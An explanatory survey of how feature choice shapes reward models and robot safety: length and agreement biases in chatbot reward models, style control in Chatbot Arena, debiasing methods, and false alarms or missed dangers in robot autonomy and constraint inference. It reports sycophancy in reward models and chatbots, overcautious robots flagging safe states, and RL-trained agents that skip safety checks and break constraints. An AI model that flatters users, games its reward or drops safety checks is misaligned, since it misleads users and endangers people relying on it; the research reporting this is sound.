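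Removing relevant features can be disastrous. In one experiment, the feeding robot succeeded in 97.3% of attempts when its reward model could observe what happened to the food, and in 4.0% when it couldn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. Another robot with the same limited input, but trained on the true reward, succeeded in 99.0% of attempts. The robot could therefore feed someone without observing the food, but the reward model needed that information to learn what counted as success. (The 97.3% is far above the 60.3% in the main experiment, although both reward models had all the relevant features, so results on this task vary a lot with the training set-up.)

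The scratching task needed a different kind of feature. To count as a scratch, the tool must touch the target, move far enough from its previous point of contact and not press too hard. The reward model's input contained all this information, but the model failed to learn the rule even with more data, a larger network, no nuisance features and error-free preferences. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added one feature, "scratched", which recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully. This feature adds no new information to the input, but it gives the model a central part of the true reward. The result shows that the right feature can help a lot, but it doesn't show how a developer would find one.

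These failures aren't inevitable. In a fourth task, a simulated robot had to run, and its true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed. A reward model trained on 52,326 comparisons correctly preferred the successful behaviour. The main experiments also used small networks as reward models, trained on a fixed set of comparisons. A developer who had collected new comparisons while the reaching arm was learning would probably have noticed the spinning and corrected it.

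### Why more comparisons may not help

In Tien and colleagues' experiments, increasing the training data from 780 comparisons to 52,326 of the same kind raised the robots' success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% on feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% on reaching.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) describes two ways a nuisance feature can gain influence when a language model learns from preferences. The feature may be more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, or it may correlate with a relevant feature and so share some of its predictive power. Both effects depend on the data source, so collecting more comparisons from the same source doesn't remove them.

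Reward models often measure qualities such as correctness poorly, so a feature that is easy to measure, such as length, can receive weight as a substitute. If raters followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and the model could measure everything they judged by, unlimited data would reduce the weight on any other feature to zero, unless it was perfectly correlated with the relevant ones.

Moya and colleagues address this by adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of answers that are equally good but differ in a nuisance feature, and each answer is labelled the winner half the time. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives both answers the same score, so training pushes the scores together. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally. When the researchers chose ties with large score differences, they needed fewer ties to achieve similar results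 than when they chose ties at random. The method requires a way to change the nuisance feature without changing the answer's quality.

### Agreement with the user

For chatbots, one feature that predicts human choices is whether the answer agrees with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

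A developer who cared only about held-out accuracy would keep the agreement feature. But a chatbot trained to agree may become sycophantic, seeking approval in unwanted ways such as endorsing a user's mistakes.

Sharma and colleagues measured how sycophancy changed when answers were optimized against the reward model used to train Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2. When the reward model chose the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy decreased. During reinforcement learning, some kinds increased, including one of those two. When the researchers added an explicit user request for truthful answers to the reward model's input, it consistently selected less sycophantic answers, so added context can counteract a nuisance feature such as sycophancy.

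In another test, where users stated misconceptions, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the effect of agreement, because the agreeing answers were also more detailed. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

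Agreement is not always a fault, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

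| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The paper concludes that people's preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This conclusion fits the data from HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than the data from Chatbot Arena, where the gap was widest for invalid moral claims.

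The results also suggest that agreement alone is too crude a feature. A reward model should score agreement with a true claim differently from agreement with a false one, so it needs information about both whether the answer agrees and whether the claim is true. If it can't distinguish true claims from false ones, it may learn to reward agreement in general.

Recent reward models still favour agreement with users' wrong suggestions. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five models on questions that each could answer correctly without a hint. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred agreement in 24% to 63% of cases. The rate was 31% for Skywork-Reward-V2, which led RewardBench 2. The researchers tried to remove the part of the models' activations that represented agreement, but they couldn't reduce this bias without also losing helpful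 agreement or causing other problems.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Developers can also include a nuisance feature to estimate and remove its effect. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applies this method to Chatbot Arena's ranking of chatbots. The usual ranking gives each chatbot a Bradley–Terry score based on users' votes. If users like long answers, a chatbot that writes them gets a higher score, even if its answers are otherwise no better.

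Style control adds terms for four features of the answers: length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. The chance that chatbot $A$ beats chatbot $B$ becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{x_{A,k} - x_{B,k}}{x_{A,k} + x_{B,k}}\right).$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the chatbots' scores, $x_{A,k}$ is the amount of style feature $k$ in $A$'s answer, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.02 before normalisation, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression estimates all the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ values together, but the ranking uses only the $\beta$ values.

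| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When two chatbots are equally good, an answer that is one unit longer on the normalised scale has a 56% chance of winning instead of 50%. One extra unit of lists raises the chance only to 51%. If a chatbot wins 60% of its votes against a rival with answers that are always one unit longer than the rival's, it would win about 54% without the length effect.

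The table also shows why leaving out a nuisance feature may not remove its influence. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. The chatbots' own scores can absorb the effect of length in the same way.

With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and emotional tone to the controls. Length still had by far the largest effect, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another ranking that also controls for loading time, which can affect a vote but isn't part of the answer.

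Style control can also bring a measure closer to human judgement. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) used regression to adjust for answer length in a benchmark where a language model judges chatbots. The adjusted results correlated better than the originals with Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by human votes. However, those voters also favour long answers, so the better correlation doesn't show that the adjustment was exactly the right size.

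### Removing style from a reward model

Adding a separate term for length may not be enough to correct a reward model that reads text, because the rest of the model can still pick up length from the words. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, instead change the model's internal activity. They look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five style features:

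- length
- number of paragraphs
- exclamation marks
- bold text
- overlap with the words of the question

When the model scores an answer, the method replaces the activity of these neurons with its median value to estimate what the scores would be if the answers had the same style. It changes less than 2% of the neurons and requires no retraining.

They compared it with two corrections for length alone: a fixed penalty per character, and a regression that estimates the effect of length and subtracts it. The table shows accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy part of the benchmark and the plainer style in the hard part.

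| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Length regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Neurons | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Length regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
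| FsfairX | Neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The regression overcorrected FsfairX, which became much better at the hard part than the easy part. Shinoda and colleagues present the neuron method as avoiding such trade-offs, but on this benchmark it avoids them largely because it changes very little.

It looks more useful in chatbot training. The researchers used GRM to label training data for a Llama chatbot, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare the chatbot's answers with its own:

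| Correction to GRM | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Length penalty | 40.2% | 44.5% |
| Neurons | 50.1% | 41.9% |

The neuron method improved both the ordinary and the adjusted win rate. The length penalty gave the best adjusted win rate but the worst ordinary one, so whether it is an improvement depends on whether extra length bothers or helps the user. With a different chatbot, Gemma, the neuron method lowered GRM's ordinary win rate from 57.2% to 56.6%.

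### When removal goes wrong

Longer answers are sometimes better because they are more complete. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents another correction for length, acknowledges that people often prefer detailed explanations and sometimes ask for them. LMSYS gives the example that including the reasoning may make an answer both longer and better.

Suppose raters add 0.1 points for every extra 100 words, whatever they contain, and another 0.4 if those words contain useful detail. If half of the extra text in the data is useful, a regression on length alone will estimate an effect of about 0.3 points per 100 words. Only 0.1 of this is due to length itself and should be removed. Subtracting the full 0.3 leaves an answer with 100 more words of useful detail only 0.2 points ahead, instead of 0.4. Adding a feature for useful detail would fix this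 by letting the regression estimate the two effects separately.

Developers seem to have overcorrected some current reward models for length. Fein and colleagues tested whether models scored correct answers to school mathematics problems above incorrect ones of about 180 words. An older model did better when the correct answer was padded to about 480 words. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, did worse with the padded answer and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above it.

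Penalising one feature can also shift a chatbot's behaviour towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Reward-V2, subtracting up to 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. The largest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence.

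The researchers attribute this to the penalty discouraging hedging, which takes up words, on top of reward models' existing preference for confident answers. Fein and colleagues found that preference in all five of their models, whose average accuracy dropped by 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. However, shorter answers may also have lowered accuracy directly, by leaving less room for reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

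Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true reward of every answer in the set is known. The same corrected reward model can improve one chatbot and harm another because the chatbots start with different tendencies. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to another nuisance feature. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different chatbots, or to select among their answers, and then measuring the quality of the results and features the correction didn't target, such as confidence and sycophancy.

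## How new features can make safe states look unsafe

A feature can be relevant, improve predictions and still make a robot more hesitant. When the campus robot starts recording visibility at crosswalks, it may start asking for help at crossings that its supervisor has approved for weeks. A false alarm is a state that the person would approve but the system treats as unsafe, so these crossings are false alarms if the supervisor would still approve them.

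### The condition that later papers dropped

In 2020, Basich and colleagues tried to prevent this problem with a definition that required a new feature to make the feedback profile more accurate and to leave every well-predicted state well predicted. It's unclear whether their experiments enforced the second requirement, because the algorithm's numbered steps check only the gain in accuracy, while a later passage refers to two checks.

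By 2021, Basich and colleagues had dropped the requirement. They remark instead that a new feature can never make a well-predicted state indiscriminate, which they call "trivially true". A feature that doesn't affect a state leaves its predictions unchanged, and one that does splits the state into parts, so the original state no longer exists. They repeat the remark in their 2022 paper.

The argument is correct about entries in the robot's model, but it doesn't account for the places those entries describe. Once the robot records visibility, the entry "crosswalk with light traffic" splits into two, one for clear views and one for blocked views. The robot still has to cross the same crosswalks, so a designer needs to know whether it can still predict the supervisor's answer at each one.

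An indiscriminate state is one where feedback is unpredictable, but it isn't necessarily unsafe. Feedback in an unsafe state can be perfectly predictable, as when the supervisor refuses a door every time. In practice, though, a cautious system treats unpredictable and unsafe states in much the same way, by asking for help or handing over control.

### Splits that reveal a real difference

Suppose the robot has asked to use one type of crosswalk 100 times, and a state needs more than 85% approval to count as well predicted. Adding visibility splits the record like this:

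| Crosswalks | Requests | Approvals | Approval rate | Above 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 92 | 92% | Yes |
| Clear view | 80 | 80 | 100% | Yes |
| Blocked view | 20 | 12 | 60% | No |

All eight refusals came at crosswalks with a blocked view, so the feature exposed a real risk. The 2020 condition would have excluded the feature, and the robot would have kept predicting 92% approval at such crosswalks. This is a better reason to drop the condition than the one Basich and colleagues give.

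A relevant feature always lowers confidence in approval for some requests. It splits a state into parts with different approval rates, and the original rate is the average of those rates, weighted by the number of requests, so at least one part must have a rate below the original. If the overall approval rate is 92%, up to 53% of the requests could fall in a part that fails the 85% threshold.

The 60% rate at blocked crossings also suggests that another feature is missing, perhaps the speed of the traffic, and the feature search can now focus on those crossings. Until the search finds that feature, a robot that asks for help at every blocked crossing will raise about three false alarms for every two justified ones. If the robot can't measure the feature, the false alarms will continue indefinitely.

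### Parts with too little data

An irrelevant feature can cause false alarms without revealing anything. Suppose the supervisor approves 92% of crossings whatever the colour of the kerb, and the robot adds kerb colour anyway. It estimates the approval rate in each part with the formula that adds one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal:

$$\frac{\text{approvals} + 1}{\text{visits} + 2}$$

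After five visits, a part passes the 85% threshold only if the supervisor approved all five. Five approvals give an estimate of 6/7, or 86%, but four give only 5/7, or 71%. The chance of at least one refusal in five visits is $1 - 0.92^5$, so the part fails 34% of the time even though nothing is wrong with it.

| Visits to the part | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 100% |
| 5 | 34% |
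| 10 | 57% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 100 | 1% |

Ten visits are worse than five because they give more chances for a refusal, and one refusal is still enough to fail the part. Features with many values also make false alarms more likely. If kerb colour had six values with five visits each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 92%.

The 2021 algorithm has a check against chance results, but it only limits where the robot searches for features. One refusal in five visits isn't surprising from a 95%-consistent supervisor, so the robot wouldn't search this part for features, but the planner would still use the low estimate. If the planner required an estimated override rate below 5%, as in the blocked-road simulation, a new part would need at least 19 visits without an override under this formula.

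Basich and colleagues' 2020 feedback profile added up the effects of single features and pairs of features instead of using a simple table of this kind, so the robot could make predictions for a new part from data on similar ones. Nearly every state in the campus simulation ended up at the right level of autonomy, so false alarms can't have been common by the end. A robot that visits some places only a few times a year would have much less data to correct false alarms there.

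### Caution about unfamiliar features

A feature may have been absent, or have had the same value, throughout training. The system then has no evidence about how much the feature matters. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, study a robot whose designer has written a reward for grass and dirt but never thought about lava. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, instead of taking it literally. The model is

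$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big).$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the set of feature weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ is the set the designer really wants, and $\tilde M$ is the training environment. The term $\tilde\phi$ gives the average feature totals the robot would collect in $\tilde M$ by following $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing weights.

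If the training environment contains no lava, the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every reward the designer could have written. The weight on lava therefore drops out of the formula, and the robot remains as uncertain about that weight as it was at the start. The robot then plans to avoid states whose reward is uncertain.

One way to penalize uncertainty is to subtract two standard deviations from each state's expected reward. Suppose a state is known to be worth 1, and we add a feature that is present there and whose weight has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The state's score falls from 1 to $1 - 2 \times 1 = -1$, although the state hasn't changed. With four such features whose weights are independent, the standard deviation is 2 and the score is −3.

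This rule would make the robot avoid lava, but also a harmless gravel path it had never seen. Lava was dangerous in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, so avoiding it was always right, and the tests can't show how often the robot would avoid something harmless.

A redundant feature can have the same effect. In another of their examples, two sensors always agree during training about which cells are targets. In the test environment, some cells look like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot can't tell which sensor the reward should depend on, so it goes to a target that both sensors recognise.

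The amount of caution also depends on the planning rule. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes alternatives, such as maximising the worst-case reward for each state or for a whole trajectory. If the robot samples 100 weights from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation above and uses the lowest, that weight is typically about −2.5, so the state worth 1 scores about −1.5. More samples would lower the score further.

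*UBP2* (2026) tested a general form of caution, a penalty on uncertain plans, in four simulated robot tasks. The penalty lowered the average success rate from 72% to 44%. Success fell in all four tasks, though the results for single tasks varied a lot between runs. The paper suggests that uncertainty in these tasks was a useful guide to what the robot should explore but a poor guide to risk.

Experience could correct a false alarm of this kind. If the noise in each observation of the new feature is as large as the robot's initial uncertainty, the state's score becomes positive after four observations that show no effect. But a robot that avoids the state never makes those observations, so someone has to tell it that the state is safe or make it go there.

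### False alarms in constraint inference

Research on constraint inference measures false alarms more directly. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts with a known goal, such as reaching a point by a short route, and demonstrations by someone who also obeys unknown rules. If many good routes cross a cell but no demonstration enters it, the cell is probably forbidden.

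Their algorithm adds one constraint at a time, choosing the one that rules out the largest share of expected routes without ruling out any demonstration. It stops when the next constraint would improve the fit, measured by KL divergence, by less than a set threshold. A constraint that rules out a share $p$ of the expected routes reduces the divergence by $-\ln(1-p)$, so with a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm adds a constraint only if it rules out more than about 9.5% of those routes.

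With few demonstrations, all of them may miss a permitted cell by chance. If 10% of routes cross the cell, ten demonstrations will all miss it 35% of the time, but 100 almost never will. At a threshold of 0.01, the algorithm also evaluates cells that only about 1% of routes cross, and 100 demonstrations will all miss such a cell 37% of the time.

Scobee and Sastry found the same pattern in a simulated grid of 81 cells. The share of false constraints rose as they lowered the threshold and fell as they added demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints fitted the demonstrations closely, but many were false. The researchers judged a threshold of 0.1 a good balance.

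They also tested the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. It detected the obstacle but wrongly marked three free cells as constraints and missed some of the cells the obstacle occupied. A lower threshold might have found the missed cells but also added more false constraints.

Adding features makes such errors more likely, because every state, action and feature is a possible constraint. A more detailed description of the world includes more things that demonstrators happen not to do. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the algorithm could forbid any set of state-action pairs, the best explanation of the demonstrations would always be that everything the demonstrators didn't do is forbidden.

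*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) instead estimates the probability that each state is forbidden. On the same kind of grid, with 100 demonstrations, a cut-off of 0.6 gave the best overall results. Cut-offs above 0.7 produced fewer false constraints but left out too many states to explain the demonstrations well.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses a score that penalises both false alarms and missed dangers. The score is the area a method correctly marks as unsafe, divided by the total area that is marked, truly unsafe or both. In four simulated mazes, the paper's method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 and 0.379 for two earlier methods. Each method had to mark 15% of the maze as unsafe. If the truly unsafe area were also 15%, false alarms would make up about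 17% of the area marked by the new method, and about 40% and 45% for the earlier two.

Counting only safety violations would miss this difference. In one maze, an imitation-learning method spent 0.1% of its time in forbidden areas but reached the goal from only 5 of 20 starting points. Zhang and colleagues' method spent 8.5% of its time in forbidden areas and reached the goal from 17.7 of the 20 on average.

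A correctly inferred constraint can also cause false alarms when another machine uses it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, these methods learn the states in which the demonstrator can no longer avoid failure, as well as those in which it has already failed. For example, if a car travelling towards a tree at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop, the learned constraint would mark every closer position as unsafe at that speed. A car with brakes twice as strong needs only 5 metres, so some of those positions would be safe for it. Giving the predictor the car's braking ability as a feature could correct the error, provided the demonstrations came from cars with different brakes.

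### Dangers hidden by missing features

Leaving a feature out can cause the opposite error, making dangerous states look safe. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that can't distinguish some dangerous states from safe ones. For example, a self-driving car trained in a simulator without ambulances may have no feature for them, so a road with an ambulance looks the same to it as an ordinary road. The researchers call a state a blind spot if the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that the agent sees as that state.

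This is much stricter than an 85% approval threshold. A single refusal proves that a state is a blind spot, but approvals can never rule it out. For example, if 10% of visits to a state involve the dangerous situation, 20 visits will all be safe 12% of the time.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a second model to predict blind spots from the features the agent already has, rather than adding the missing feature. The agent can then ask for help in those blind spots. This works only if the danger correlates with something the agent can observe, such as the size or colour of the ambulance.

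One of their tests used a version of the game Flappy Bird in which flying high near copper pipes was dangerous, but the agent couldn't observe what the pipes were made of. The table shows results with a simulated overseer who objected only to serious mistakes:

| How the agent decided when to ask | Game reward | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| Always asked | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never asked | −316.17 | 0% |
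| Learned from corrections | −125.44 | 14% |
| Learned from all differences between its actions and demonstrations | −186.46 | 23% |
| Learned only from differences the overseer judged unacceptable | −373.46 | 5% |

Learning from corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, with questions at only 14% of steps. Treating every difference from a demonstration as a warning caused false alarms, because two different actions can both be acceptable. But removing those false alarms led to the worst result. The demonstrator flew low from the start, so the demonstrations contained little evidence about the dangerous states the agent later reached.

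Training on average reward can also teach a system to ignore a rare danger. In *TAP* (2026), AI agents carried out tasks in which acting without checking first saved steps but caused harm in about 10% of episodes. Reinforcement learning made the agents check less often. On one benchmark, all three models ended up breaking the safety constraint in almost every risky episode.

### Safeguards

Before adding a feature, developers can list every previously approved situation that would fall below the threshold, along with the number of visits behind each estimate. In the crosswalk example, the list would show 12 approvals in 20 requests at blocked views. If visibility made no difference, the chance of all eight refusals falling among those 20 requests would be about 1 in 1.5 million, so the drop is almost certainly real. A drop caused by one refusal in five visits is weak evidence. This recheck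 should lead to a review rather than automatic rejection, which would bring back the problem with the 2020 condition.

The system can also ask the person about newly flagged states. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) argues that an agent needs some outside guidance because it can't guarantee safety on its own in a fully general environment. But clearing a false alarm this way can take many questions. Under the formula above, a part with four approvals in five visits would need seven more in a row to pass the 85% threshold.

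The person can answer some of these questions before the system acts. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that generates imaginary behaviour and asks a user to label it as good, neutral or unsafe. The reward model already scores some of these examples very low, so the user can correct it if they are harmless. In a simulated navigation task, the model learned to recognise every unsafe state and the agent never entered one, while agents trained with the earlier methods failed 75% of the time. The users were simulated too, so the study doesn't show how accurately people would judge imaginary situations.

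As another safeguard, Basich and colleagues' system must get permission before it tries a new level of autonomy, and it can move only one level at a time. The researchers call this gated exploration, and they prove that a system that starts within the person's limits will stay within them.

That guarantee depends on the feature set, because a level counts as allowed if the supervisor would sometimes permit it in that state. If the robot records only that a door is closed, opening it alone counts as allowed even if the supervisor permits this only for light doors. When a new feature splits a state, the designer must decide whether each part keeps the old permission. Keeping it for every part could let the robot open heavy doors alone, while asking again about every part could mean six requests instead of one if the robot adds both door size and opening mechanism. A reasonable compromise is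 to keep the permission for parts that pass the recheck and ask about the others.

### Choosing how cautious to be

False alarms from thin data become less common if each new part starts from the approval rate of the original state. The estimate might be

$$\frac{\text{approvals} + 10 \times 0.92}{\text{visits} + 10},$$

which treats the original 92% rate as if it were worth ten visits. Four approvals in five visits now give 88%, which passes the threshold. The 12 approvals in 20 requests at blocked crossings give 71%, which still fails.

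The drawback is that the system becomes slower to notice a real danger. The table compares the two estimates for parts with five visits each:

| Error | Simple estimate | Estimate based on the original state |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging a safe part (92% approval) | 34% | 5% |
| Missing a risky part (60% approval) | 8% | 34% |

A part with no visits would also pass, with an estimate of 92%. Designers should therefore require some direct evidence about each part before the system acts there without supervision.

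The better choice depends on how common the risky parts are and how serious each error is. If one new part in ten is risky, the second estimate prevents about ten false alarms for each additional danger it misses. With the penalties used earlier for the campus robot, 10 points for a missed refusal and 1 point for a needless question, the two methods incur almost the same total penalty.

False alarms are easier to justify if a mistake could be irreversible. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) models a system that earns nothing when it declines to act and at most 1 when it acts, but can lose any amount if the action goes wrong. Such a system should accept many false alarms to avoid one disaster. A campus robot is in a similar position when it crosses a road with nobody watching, but not when it asks whether to open a light door.
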